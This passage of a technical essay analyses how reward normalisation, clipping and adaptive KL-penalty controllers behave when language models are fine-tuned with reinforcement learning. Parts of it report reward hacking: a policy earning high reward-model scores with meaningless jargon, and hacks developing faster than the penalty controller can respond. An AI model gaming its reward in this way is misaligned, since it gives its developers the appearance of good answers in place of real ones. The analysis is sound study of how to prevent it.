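Moving the penalty inside a per-group division causes a different problem. If every response in a group earns the same reward, only the penalty differs between them. The standard deviation is then β times the standard deviation of k, so β cancels and the advantage becomes −(k − mean of k)/(standard deviation of k). The penalty therefore affects that group just as strongly when β is small as when it is large. Normalising over a whole batch mostly avoids this, because a batch will usually include some prompts whose responses earn different rewards.

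### Right-or-wrong rewards

The effect is easiest to calculate when a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the policy answers correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)).

| Success rate p | Standard deviation | Multiplier, 1/std | Effective coefficient for β = 0.1 | Raw gradient, p(1 − p) | Normalised gradient, √(p(1 − p)) |
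|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.050 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 10.1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.10 |

As the success rate rises from 50% to 99%, the reward becomes five times stronger relative to a fixed penalty. The table is symmetrical, so a prompt the policy solves 1% of the time has the same multiplier as one it solves 99% of the time.

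The last two columns show an offsetting effect. When nearly all answers are correct, there is little left to learn and the gradient is small. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the GRPO update for a prompt equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average log-probability gradients of the right and wrong answers. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the update is the *variance* times the same difference. Between p = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the raw gradient shrinks by a factor of 25 and the normalised one by a factor of 5.

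Bay and Yearick leave the KL penalty out of their analysis, and adding it back shows that the counterweight affects speed more than balance. Suppose a single parameter controls the log-odds of success, L = log[p/(1 − p)]. The gradient of the objective is then

p(1 − p) × [m − β(L − L_ref)]

where m is 1 without the division and 1/std with it. The factor p(1 − p) multiplies the reward and the penalty alike, so it determines how fast the policy moves. The bracket determines where the policy stops, and there the growing multiplier has its full effect. A real language model can also drift in ways that leave p unchanged, and the penalty on that drift doesn't shrink with p(1 − p).

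Without division by the standard deviation, the policy stops when the log-odds have risen by 1/β, which is the exact optimum for a binary reward. With the division, they rise by 1/(β × std), and the standard deviation depends on p. Mroueh (2025) analyses this as a sequence of rounds in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. In each round, the policy moves to the exact optimum for the advantages calculated from the previous policy.

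If the reference policy is right half the time and β = 1, the optimum without normalisation is a success rate p of 73%. With normalisation, Mroueh's formula gives 88% after the first round, then 96%, 99.3% and 99.999% after the next three. Each rise in p reduces the standard deviation, which increases the normalised reward and raises p again, so the feedback is positive, unlike a thermostat's.

A larger β can limit the rise in success rate. With β = 2, the same policy settles at 76%, compared with 62% without normalisation. For this starting point, the threshold is β ≈ 1.5, below which the success rate rises until it is almost 1. Mroueh adds a small constant to the variance to prevent division by zero, and this also caps the multiplier. However, the cap is about 316 with the value of 0.00001 that he uses in a plot of the fixed points.

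Dymetman shows why a low effective coefficient can matter even when the checker is always right. In a toy problem with three correct answers, he compares a policy that is right 93% of the time and spreads its answers much as the base model does with one that is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. When β is small enough, the second scores higher on the objective. A model that can't represent the exact optimum may therefore collapse onto a few correct answers as β falls. Group normalisation lowers the effective coefficient most on prompts with very high or very low success rates, and on the easy ones the policy has little accuracy left to gain in exchange for the lost diversity.

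### Group size limits the multiplier

These figures assume an exact value of p. In practice, the training code estimates the standard deviation from a small group, which limits the gain. A group with one wrong answer out of N has the largest possible multiplier, N/√(N − 1). *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this maximum as nearly 3 for groups of 8 and up to about 10 for groups of 64 to 128.

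At p = 0.99, 92% of groups of 8 contain no wrong answers. Their advantages are all zero, so they provide no reward signal, but a penalty in the loss still acts on them. Averaged over all groups, the effective multiplier is 1.9 at p = 0.5, 2.3 at p = 0.9 and 2.6 at p = 0.99. As p approaches 1, it tends to √(N − 1), where N is the group size. This limit is 2.6 for groups of 8 and 7.9 for groups of 64, so a developer who increases the group size to reduce noise also strengthens the positive feedback. In the example with β = 1, groups of 8 would bring the success rate to about 91%, whereas the exact standard deviation would bring it almost to 100%.

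Groups in which every attempt receives the same reward are common. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that records Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each problem. They calculated that 44% of the problems would give no reward signal at a group size of 8, and 17% would still give none at a group size of 64. The model had solved 11.2% of the problems in either all 64 attempts or none.

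Very small groups have the opposite problem with graded rewards. With two responses, the standard deviation is half the difference between their reward-model scores, so the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the scores differ by 0.01 or by 10. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that dividing by a small standard deviation can make gradients unstable.

### Experiments on removing the division

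*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) called the uneven weighting of prompts a "question-level difficulty bias". It noted that other reinforcement learning systems usually normalise over a whole batch, which gives every prompt the same multiplier. If half the prompts in a batch have a success rate of 0.5 and half 0.99, the pooled rewards have a standard deviation of 0.44 and every prompt gets a multiplier of 2.3. Per-group normalisation would give the prompts with a 0.5 success rate a multiplier of 2 and the others a multiplier of 10.

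Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), drops the divisions by standard deviation and by response length. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics and tested it on five benchmarks. Responses kept getting longer under GRPO after the reward had levelled off, but not under Dr. GRPO, which also produced much shorter wrong answers. Since they removed both divisions together, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the standard deviation, and the length term is the more obvious explanation for a change in length. They also set β to zero, arguing that a rule-based checker doesn't become unreliable as the policy moves, so their results provide no evidence about the balance between reward and penalty.

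*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested the changes one at a time by training a one-billion-parameter model for 80 steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Standard GRPO reached an accuracy of 0.526. Dr. GRPO reached 0.529 and 0.544 with two random seeds, and was the only variant to beat the standard run with both; the variant that replaced only the length term did not. But Dr. GRPO's average gain is smaller than the difference between its two seeds, and 80 steps may be too few for a model to reach the success rates at which the multiplier grows large.

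Bay and Yearick ran a longer test on a much simpler system. They simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable parameter and a starting difficulty from Big-Math, for 150 steps with groups of 8. Very easy and very hard prompts contributed 17.0% of the total gradient with GRPO, compared with 14.3% without division by the standard deviation. For large groups, they calculated that the division raises this share from 13.9% to 24.7%. The hardest quarter of prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 without the division. Part of this lead may come from larger updates, because the standard deviation of a binary reward is never above 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update.

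Normalisation can also change where training ends up. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studied a reward with a bonus for variety within the group, under which training settles into a stable mixture of two answers. With groups of four, the predicted equilibrium is 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it, and a trained nine-billion-parameter model reached 0.695. With groups of eight, the predicted values are 0.792 and 0.713, and the trained model reached 0.717. This is good evidence that the division changes the objective, at least for rewards of this kind. On most tasks in the paper, however, normalising made only a small difference.

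### Clipping and squashing

Clipping rewards at a cap is *saturation* in control terms, because scores above the cap have no more effect on the policy update than a score at the cap. This limits the influence of extreme scores, which may be reward model errors, but the policy also gets no extra reward for genuine improvements beyond the cap.

In the three-response example, a cap of 1 gives responses B and C the same reward. At β = 1, the optimal probabilities of A, B and C change from 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 to 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16. Responses with rewards at or above the cap keep their relative probabilities from the reference, so B is now three times as likely as C. The KL falls from 0.30 to 0.12 nats per sequence.

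Clipping also limits the KL that an adaptive controller can reach by lowering β. As β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the responses at the cap, and the KL approaches the negative logarithm of their total probability under the reference. In the example this is −log 0.4, or 0.92 nats, compared with 2.30 nats without the cap. A controller with a target of 1.5 nats would keep lowering β without reaching the target. In a real run, a policy with almost no penalty might still drift past the target for reasons unrelated to the reward.

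A smooth curve avoids the abrupt loss of signal. Fu and colleagues proposed *Preference as Reward* (PAR), which scores a response from the policy against one from the reference model:

r_PAR = σ(r − r_ref)

where σ is again the logistic function and r_ref is the reward of the reference response. If there are several reference responses, PAR averages the results. The output is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the policy's response. Near any given score, the slope of the curve acts as the multiplier on the reward. The slope is 0.25 when the two scores are equal, 0.10 when the policy's score is 2 points higher, and 0.018 when it is 4 points higher. The reward's pull therefore weakens as the scores improve, whereas dividing by the standard deviation can strengthen it.

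### Which transformations prevented reward hacking

Fu and colleagues tested these choices by training Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch on about 33,000 examples, with β = 0.005. Their reward model agreed with the preference labels on about 70% of test pairs. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then judged the trained policies against the starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The win rates below are corrected for response length. The starting model has a win rate of 50% by definition, and its measured average response length is 899.

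| Transformation of the reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipping at the running mean ± one standard deviation | 0% | 3,096 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid, centred on a high reference score | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Scaling to 0–1 by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Without a reward transformation, the policy learned to earn high rewards with poor answers. In one example, it answered a request for presentation slides with a meaningless string of technical and aerospace terms. Normalising the reward by its running mean and standard deviation did not help.

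The failure of clipping is more surprising, but it happened because the limits moved with the policy. As scores rose, the running mean rose and raised the cap, so the policy could always increase its reward by pushing its scores higher. By contrast, when rewards are scaled by a running minimum and maximum, those two values can only move apart, so the multiplier never grows. In a separate test with a fixed cap, Fu and colleagues found that a lower cap reduced the reward-model score and raised the win rate. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect.

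PAR's slope is never above 0.25, so it weakens the reward at least as much as a fourfold increase in β would. Because the code normalises the advantages after adding the penalty, this weakening matters only through its effect on r/β. Fu and colleagues compared the methods at a single β, so part of PAR's advantage over the untransformed reward may come from a stronger effective penalty, which a developer could also get by raising β.

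The shape of the curve also seems to matter. A sigmoid without the reference score has the same range and maximum slope, yet it did substantially worse. A curve that stayed flat at first and then rose steeply led to reward hacking late in training. The 0–1 range does not restrain the policy by itself, since at β = 0.005 the exact optimum can still multiply the odds between two responses by up to e^200. When Fu and colleagues trained for a second epoch, the win rate fell for minimum–maximum scaling but held up for PAR.

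A further experiment compared PAR with the untransformed reward on a different dialogue dataset and four base models. With PPO and no transformation, the win rate of Gemma2-9B fell to zero after about 2,600 steps, while PAR stayed stable. Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward. PAR helped less with GRPO. On Llama3.1-8B, PAR ended with a win rate near 0.62 and the untransformed reward with 0.52, but on Qwen3-4B the untransformed reward was slightly ahead, at 0.84 against 0.81.

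Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR mainly helps methods like PPO, which train a second network to predict rewards, because bounded rewards are easier to predict. GRPO has no such network. GRPO's division by the group standard deviation offers another explanation. If all the responses in a group have similar scores, the sigmoid shrinks the differences between them and their standard deviation by roughly the same factor, its local slope, so the division largely restores the original advantages. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations. In either case, a developer who squashes rewards and then divides by a group standard deviation may get little of the intended restraint.

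### What a change of reward scale does to the controller

Stooke and colleagues tested how the scale of the reward affects an adaptive penalty. They multiplied the rewards in a simulated robot task by 0.1, 1 and 10, keeping the cost limit at 25 and the gains of the proportional–integral controller fixed. The best policy is the same in all three cases, but the penalty coefficient λ needed to reach it is 100 times larger when rewards are multiplied by 10 than when they are multiplied by 0.1. At the largest scale, the controller behaved as if its gains had been divided by 10, and λ had not fully converged by the end of training.

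Their remedy was to multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' sizes:

‖gradient of the reward objective‖ / ‖gradient of the cost objective‖

A coefficient of 1 then always means that reward and cost have equal influence on the update. With this change, training was almost identical at all three reward scales. Stooke and colleagues suggested that running normalisation of rewards and costs might work as well, but did not test it.

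The RLHF rules that *multiply* β are less sensitive to reward scale. If the rewards become ten times larger, log β has to rise by a constant, and the size of its steps doesn't depend on its current value, so the gains don't need retuning. However, β takes 117 updates to grow tenfold at Ziegler and colleagues' limit of 2% per update, and the policy trains with too weak a penalty in the meantime. One-off normalisation avoids most of this delay at the start of a run.

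### Two loops acting on one ratio

When running normalisation and an adaptive β operate together with the penalty outside the division, both change the effective coefficient:

log(effective coefficient) = log β + log s

The β controller responds to the KL, and the normaliser responds to the spread of the rewards. Neither takes account of the other.

Suppose the policy is improving and s halves over 100 updates. To keep the effective coefficient constant, β must double, rising by 0.7% per update. With a gain of 0.1, Ziegler and colleagues' rule raises β this fast only when the KL is 7% above target. If the target is 6 nats per sequence, the KL stays near 6.4 for as long as s keeps falling, because integral action can fully cancel a constant disturbance but this one grows steadily. The slower library setting limits the rise to about 0.5% per update, so β rises too slowly and the KL keeps climbing.

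The loops can also correct the same disturbance twice. If a developer switches to a reward model whose scores are three times as spread out, the KL begins to rise and the controller raises β, by a factor of up to 2.7 over the next 50 updates. Meanwhile, the running standard deviation adapts to the new scores and cancels the change by itself. β is then far too high, the KL falls below target, and the controller needs about another 50 updates at its maximum rate to undo its correction.

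With binary rewards, the success rate determines whether normalisation reinforces or counteracts the controller. Raising β tends to lower the success rate. If the rate was above 50%, the standard deviation grows and the normalised reward gets weaker, which reinforces the controller's action and increases the loop gain. If it was below 50%, the standard deviation shrinks and the normalised reward gets stronger, which partly cancels the action. The same controller settings could therefore respond too slowly on hard problems and too strongly on easy ones.

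Some methods deliberately add a second controller on the reward side. *EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu et al., 2025) aims to hold the policy's entropy at a target value. It multiplies positive advantages by 1 + α and negative ones by 1 − α, and a proportional–integral controller sets α from the entropy error. For a binary reward with success rate p, this scales the reward's effect on the success rate by 1 + α(1 − 2p). At p = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the effect is reduced by 40%. The KL would then fall, and a β controller in the same run would weaken the penalty in response.

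The simplest way to avoid such conflicts is to let only one loop change r/β. A developer can fix the reward scale before training, or subtract the penalty before normalising over the whole batch so that the division affects both terms. If the reward has to be normalised before the penalty is subtracted, it helps to record the product βs alongside β, because the strength of the penalty can change a lot while β stays steady.

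## When the coefficient loop settles and when it oscillates

Whether an adaptive β brings the KL to its target depends on how far the KL moves when β changes and how long that takes. A simple model of these two effects gives rough limits on the controller's gain. The model is an illustration, not a published theorem. It treats the policy as a single number, its KL, and assumes that training always moves toward the exact optimum for the current β.

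### How far the KL moves

The derivation starts from the logarithm of the exact optimum, a form that appears in the proof in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026):

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β + constant

The constant is −log Z. The log-ratio of policy to reference is therefore r/β − log Z, and its average over the policy's own samples is the KL. With t = 1/β,

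KL = t E[r] − log Z

The derivative of log Z with respect to t is E[r], and the derivative of E[r] is Var(r), both under the optimal policy. Two terms cancel, leaving dKL/dt = t Var(r). A 1% rise in β is a 1% fall in t, so

dKL/d ln β = −Var(r)/β²

The right-hand side is minus the variance of the log-ratio. Training code already computes the log-ratio of every sampled response, so a developer can estimate the KL's sensitivity to β from a single batch, provided the policy is near its optimum.

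Dividing by the KL turns this into a proportional sensitivity, S = Var(r)/(β² KL), which is the percentage by which the KL falls when β rises by 1%. Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation σ. The optimum then has the same spread but a mean that is higher by σ²/β, and

KL = σ²/(2β²)

S is then exactly 2, so a 1% rise in β cuts the KL by about 2%. For small divergences, S is also close to 2 for most other reward distributions. In the three-response example, S is 2.1 at β = 1, 1.5 at β = 0.5 and 0.45 at β = 0.25, where the KL is approaching its upper limit.

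Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model to have variance 1 on the reference policy's samples. With σ = 1, the Gaussian formula gives β = 0.29 for a target of 6 nats per sequence and 0.22 for a target of 10. At 6 nats, the average reward would be about 3.5 standard deviations above the reference policy's average. Only about one in 3,700 reference samples scores that high, so the formula depends on the shape of the reward distribution's tail, where there are few samples.

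### A policy that adapts at once

Suppose that the policy reaches its new optimum before the next KL reading. Let b be the difference between log β and the value of log β that would produce the target KL. In the Gaussian case KL/target = exp(−2b), so for small b the relative error is about −2b. Ziegler and colleagues' rule adds K times the relative error to log β:

b_new = b − 2Kb = (1 − 2K) b

With K = 0.1, each update shrinks the error to 80% of its previous size. A KL that starts 10% above target is about 8% above it at the next reading and 6% at the one after. If K is greater than 0.5, the factor 1 − 2K is negative and every correction overshoots, so the KL alternates above and below the target. If K is greater than 1, each error is larger than the last and the loop is unstable.

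For other reward distributions, S replaces the 2, so the loop gain is SK. Near the ceiling in the three-response example, where S = 0.45, the same K = 0.1 removes 4.5% of the error per update, and halving the error takes 15 updates instead of three.

The loop gain also depends on the form of the update. Gao and colleagues multiply β by exp(α(KL − target)), which measures the error in nats rather than as a fraction of the target. Their α therefore has the same effect as K = α × target, so raising the target from 0.1 to 6 nats without changing α raises the loop gain 60-fold.

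An additive rule has a different weakness, because its loop gain falls as rewards grow. *Forecast Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Electricity Load Scheduling* (2026), a study of dairy farms, adds corrections directly to the coefficient that penalizes the KL of each policy update. It introduced this controller because changing electricity prices alter the size of the rewards, and it reports smoother convergence. But if rewards double, the coefficient must double to hold the same KL, and the loop gain halves.

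### A policy that lags behind

A language model needs many gradient steps to approach a new optimum. Suppose that at each update it closes only a fraction a of the remaining gap. With k = log(KL/target), the loop has two equations:

k_new = k + a(−2b − k)

b_new = b + Kk

The first describes the training step and the second the controller. Together they give a quadratic equation for λ, the factor by which a deviation changes at each update:

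λ² − (2 − a)λ + 1 − a + 2aK = 0

If K is greater than a/8, the solutions are complex numbers, so the KL swings above and below the target (*ringing*). Each update multiplies the size of the swings by √(1 − a(1 − 2K)), so they die out if K is below 0.5 and grow if it is above 0.5.

When a = 0.05, ringing starts at K = 0.00625. Ziegler and colleagues used K = 0.1, which is 16 times that value. The table also includes K = 0.0256, the gain for 256 samples per batch and a horizon of 10,000. The decay time is the number of updates it takes for the swings to shrink to 37% of their initial size.

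| Fraction of the gap closed per update, a | Gain, K | Period of the swings, updates | Decay time, updates | Each swing as a share of the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 33 | 11 | 24% |
| 0.2 | 0.0256 | No visible swings | 9.5 | – |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 63 | 49 | 52% |
| 0.05 | 0.0256 | 139 | 41 | 18% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 141 | 249 | 75% |
| 0.01 | 0.0256 | 283 | 210 | 51% |

With a = 0.05 and K = 0.1, a peak 10% above the target is followed about 32 updates later by a trough about 5% below it, then by a peak less than 3% above it. The loop is stable, but a developer who watched only the first 50 updates might think it was unstable.

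Raising the gain K makes a ringing loop settle more slowly. The decay time is roughly 2/[a(1 − 2K)] updates, so it depends largely on the speed of the policy but grows with K. A developer who triples K because the KL is above its target will get faster oscillations that last longer.

Adding a proportional term to log β, equal to P times the current log error, k, does help, because oscillation then starts only when K exceeds a(1 + 2P)²/8. With a = 0.05 and K = 0.1, P = 1.5 is just enough to remove the swings, and the decay time falls from 49 updates to about 10. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel used the same remedy for their oscillating Lagrange multiplier. However, the coefficient becomes jumpier, because a reading 10% above target now raises β by about 15% immediately.

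### Old measurements

The KL reading may also be out of date. In Ziegler and colleagues' formula, the current policy's KL determines the next β, while the current batch still uses the old one. A correction therefore shows up one reading later than in the instant model, even if the policy adapts fully. Generating responses on separate machines while training continues can add several more updates of delay.

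If the reading is d updates old and the policy otherwise adapts at once, the loop becomes

b_new = b − 2K × (b from d updates ago)

Mathematicians know this equation well. Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0*, credits Levin, Kuruklis and others with the exact condition for it to settle, which here is

0 < 2K < 2 cos(dπ/(2d + 1))

*New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (Berezansky and Braverman, 2009) gives the condition for settling without ringing, 2K ≤ d^d/(d + 1)^(d+1). The table shows both conditions as limits on K.

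| Age of the reading, updates | Largest K without ringing | K must be below this to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.074 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.022 | 0.092 |
| 16 | 0.011 | 0.048 |

At a gain of K = 0.1, the loop settles smoothly when the delay is one update, oscillates before settling when the delay is two to seven updates, and never settles when the delay is eight or more. For long delays, the stability limit is close to K × d = π/4, or 0.79, where d is the delay in updates, so doubling the delay halves the largest gain at which the loop still settles.

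In asynchronous training, the delay can vary from one update to the next. Berezansky and Braverman quote a condition that covers this case. For K = 0.1, it guarantees that the loop settles if the delay never exceeds six updates.

These results describe small deviations. For larger ones, the model has an exact counterpart if the update is exponential and unclipped. With x = KL/target,

x_new = x exp[2K(1 − x_delayed)]

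where x_delayed is the value of x from d updates ago. This is the delayed logistic equation, which comes from biology, and *Stability Region for Logistic Difference Equations* (2015) gives the same limit for small deviations from its equilibrium.

Beyond the stability limit, clipping keeps the swings from growing indefinitely. With K = 0.1 and a delay of eight updates, small swings grow, but the correction stops growing once the relative error reaches 0.2. Treating the swing as a sine wave, a standard approximation in control engineering, gives a permanent cycle that reaches about 24% either side of the target and repeats every 34 updates. This cycle might look like ordinary noise on a training chart.

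Smoothing the KL readings also adds delay. In this model, an exponential moving average that keeps 90% of its old value at each update has the same effect as a policy with a = 0.1. Hu and colleagues use that much smoothing for the KL in GAC, their controller for mixing reinforcement learning with imitation. In a β controller, the same smoothing would cause ringing at any K above 0.0125 if the policy itself responded quickly.

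### When doubling and halving never stops

The original PPO rule doubles β when the KL rises above 1.5 times the target and halves it when the KL falls below 0.67 times the target. In the Gaussian model, doubling β divides the KL by four. If the KL starts at 1.6 times the target, the rule doubles β and the KL falls to 0.4 times the target. The rule then halves β, the KL returns to 1.6 times the target, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

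The loop can oscillate because a correction can move the KL from one side of the dead band to the other. Each correction changes the KL by a factor of 4, but the highest KL in the band is only 2.25 times the lowest. The loop cycles endlessly for about 41% of starting values of β, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and settles for the other 59%.

RLlib's version has a wider band, from half the target to twice the target, and raises β by a smaller factor. Multiplying β by 1.5 divides the KL by 2.25, so a KL just above the upper threshold falls to about 0.9 times the target. Halving β multiplies the KL by 4, so a KL just below the lower threshold rises to just under the upper one. Every starting point therefore ends in the band. This avoids the cycle but makes control less precise, since the KL can remain at 1.9 times the target indefinitely. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (2021),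 which studies agents that learn to choose partners for cooperation, used the same thresholds and factors with a target of 0.01 nats per action.

Schulman and colleagues wrote that the KL of an update was occasionally far from the target, but that such cases were rare and β quickly adjusted. They did not describe endless cycles. One likely reason is that PPO takes only a few rounds of gradient steps on each batch, too few to reach the optimum for the new β. If doubling β divides the KL by less than 2.25, the correction cannot move the KL from one side of the band to the other. Random variation between batches would also break up a regular cycle. And they might not have considered a KL alternating between 0.4 and 1.6 times the target to be far off.

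### Overshoot from a cold start

A run starts with the KL at zero, so Ziegler and colleagues' rule begins by cutting β at its maximum rate. How far the KL then overshoots its target depends on how fast the policy moves.

The equations for small deviations can't start from a KL of zero, because its logarithm is infinite. A Gaussian version of gradient training avoids this problem. Let y be the square root of KL/target, which is proportional to how far the average reward has moved, and let B be β divided by the value that gives the target KL. Then

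y_new = y + a(1 − By)

The reward pushes the policy with constant force, and the penalty pulls it back in proportion to β and to the distance it has moved. Near the target, the policy behaves like the lagging policy described earlier. Far from the target, a small β removes the restraint, but the policy's speed stays limited.

Suppose the target is 6 nats per sequence, a = 0.05, K = 0.1, and the initial β is exactly right. The run goes as follows.

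| Update | KL, nats per sequence | β relative to the correct value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 6.1 | 0.54 |
| 54 | 9.6 | 0.80 |
| 81 | 5.9 | 1.28 |
| 93 | 4.9 | 1.10 |

The KL passes its target at update 32, when β has fallen by almost half. It then peaks at 60% above target and stays too high until about update 80. With a fixed β, the KL would have risen smoothly to 6 nats without exceeding it, but it would have taken 58 updates to get within 10%. The controller caused the whole overshoot by lowering β in response to an error that would have disappeared with β fixed.

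Windup builds for longer when the policy is slower. With a = 0.01, β falls to about 11% of its starting value, and the KL peaks about 210 updates into the run at 14 to 15 nats, roughly 2.4 times the target. The penalty is weakest just as the policy passes the target and moves towards responses where the reward model is less reliable.

A simple precaution is to hold β fixed until the KL either reaches the target or stops rising. If the KL levels off below the target, β is too high and the controller should start cutting it. Another precaution is a floor on β. *Introducing Neuromodulation in Deep Neural Networks to Learn Adaptive Behaviours* (2018) added a fixed range for β to the PPO rule. But a floor prevents windup only if it is close to the value the run will eventually need. In the example with a = 0.05, a floor at one-hundredth of the starting β would have changed nothing.

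### When pressure grows faster than β

The 2% limit also determines how fast a disturbance can grow before the controller can no longer hold the KL constant. If the spread of the rewards grows by a constant percentage per update, perhaps because the policy has started producing a kind of response that the reward model scores far too high, β has to grow at the same rate to keep the KL where it is.

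As with the drifting reward scale in the previous section, the KL then stays above target, by 10% if the pressure grows 1% per update and by 20% if it grows 2%. At 20% the clip takes effect and β can't rise faster than 2% per update, so if the pressure grows faster than that, the KL keeps rising. At 3% growth, the KL in the Gaussian model with a fully adapted policy doubles about every 36 updates and is seven times as large after 100. If the pressure then stops growing, β needs another 49 updates at its maximum rate to catch up.

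Real rewards can't grow forever, and a lagging policy would take longer to respond to them. But the calculation shows that judging this controller by its behaviour in quiet periods can be misleading. A rule that keeps the KL within 1% of its target for a thousand updates may have almost no influence during the fifty updates in which a reward hack develops.

One remedy is to add a penalty that takes effect without waiting for β to adjust. The neuromodulation paper, following an earlier suggestion, adds a squared penalty on any KL above twice the target and reports that this improved performance. The penalty is zero below that threshold and acts within the same policy update when the KL jumps above it. The paper's controller acts on the KL between successive policies, but the same penalty would work for total drift.

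Raising the 2% limit would also help, but it would let more noise through. In GAC, Hu and colleagues cap the change in the mixing weight at each step. When they raised the cap from 0.01 to 0.02, the frequency of large changes in the weight rose from 3% to 8%.

The loop handles sudden changes more easily than sustained growth, provided the changes are far enough apart. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting human judgements and retrained the reward model 19 more times, reinitialising its final layer each time. If those retrainings divided the labels evenly, the early ones in a style task came about 50 updates apart and the later ones up to 180 apart. With a = 0.05, the decay time is 49 updates, so more than a third of the disturbance from an early retraining would remain when the next reward model arrived.

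### How measurement noise reaches β

The controller responds to random measurement error in the KL as it does to a real change, so noise moves β. The model gives the size of both the noise and its effect on β.

In the Gaussian case, the log-ratio of a single response has a variance of 2 × KL. An average over n independent responses therefore has a relative error of about

√(2/(n × KL))

At a KL of 6 nats per sequence, the typical error in the measured KL is 1.8% with 1,024 responses and 3.6% with 256. Small KL targets are much harder to measure accurately. At 0.04 nats per sequence with 64 responses, the typical error is 88% of the KL.

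If the policy adapts at once and K = 0.1, β varies around its correct value with a standard deviation of one-sixth of the relative noise. With a = 0.05, the standard deviation rises to 0.39 times the noise, because the policy lags and the controller accumulates more errors before the KL responds. The KL itself then varies by 0.35 times the noise. For Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, β therefore varies randomly by about 0.7% and the KL by about 0.6%, which hardly matters.

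Noise therefore seems a poor reason to use a very low gain when batches are large and the target is several nats. It does justify one when the target is small or the controller has a proportional term. With P = 1.5 and readings that vary by 1.8%, the proportional term alone would change β by about 2.7% between updates. Under the PPO rule, one noisy reading just beyond the dead band can double β.

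### Where real training departs from the model

Stability depends heavily on the assumed reward distribution. If the reference policy's rewards follow an exponential distribution, whose upper tail is much fatter than a Gaussian's, S is about 11 instead of 2 at a KL of 6 nats. A 1% rise in β then cuts the KL by about 11%, and the stability limit for a lagging policy falls from K = 0.5 to K = 0.089. Ziegler and colleagues' gain of 0.1, which is well below the limit in the Gaussian case, would be just over it here. The PPO doubling rule would do even worse, since one doubling would take the KL from 6 nats to about 0.2.

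With even fatter tails, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite for every β, so the exact optimum doesn't exist and there is nothing to linearise. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies how such heavy-tailed reward errors affect KL-penalised training. By contrast, rewards with a fixed maximum reduce S as the policy approaches the best responses, which makes the loop slow but safe.

The model also treats a as constant. In the gradient version, the policy's speed is proportional to both the learning rate and β, so a falls when either does. If the learning rate declines over a run, a controller with a fixed K oscillates more towards the end than at the beginning. Training can also move the policy in ways unrelated to the reward, and changing β then affects the KL less than the model predicts.

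The model's central premise, that no single β suits every run, has some support. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) used a PID-controlled penalty to train models of different sizes because a fixed β produced different divergences at different sizes. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the median β that the controller chose ranged from 0.09 to 0.20, depending on how reliably the lie detector used in training caught lies. If the KL is proportional to 1/β², a fixed β would have produced KLs that differed by a factor of about five across those settings.

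The Gaussian model is less accurate for the controller in Zhou's Pixelis, which integrates the error twice. With Zhou's default gains, it predicts growing oscillations whenever the policy closes less than about 28% of the gap per update. At a = 0.05, the oscillations would grow by 5% per update, with a period of about 32 updates, until they hit the controller's limits. But Zhou reports that the per-token KL stayed near its target of 0.15 during 8,000 online updates, with 95% of readings no higher than about 0.19.

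This may be because Pixelis has a different plant. During online training, its KL compares the policy with a moving average of the policy, not with a frozen reference. That average gradually catches up, so the KL falls whenever the policy changes more slowly, even if β stays the same. The KL therefore reflects recent movement more than total drift, and probably responds faster to β. The limits on β and on the accumulated error may also have contained any oscillation. Without the full record of β over time, it is hard to say which of these mattered most.

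Published work on adaptive KL penalties mostly reports how particular runs behaved and does not derive limits on the gain. Hu and colleagues give a mathematical stability argument for GAC, but its controller adjusts a mixing weight, and they offer the argument as motivation for their design rather than as a guarantee.

A developer can measure S and a for a particular training system with a method that process engineers use on furnaces and chemical plants. Midway through a run, the developer switches off the adaptive rule, raises β by 20% and records the KL until it levels off. In the Gaussian model, the KL would fall by about 31%. The size of the actual fall gives S, and the number of updates needed to complete 63% of it is roughly 1/a. Ringing starts at K = a/(4S), so these two measurements from one run are enough to choose a gain.

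## Published stability results for penalties and multipliers

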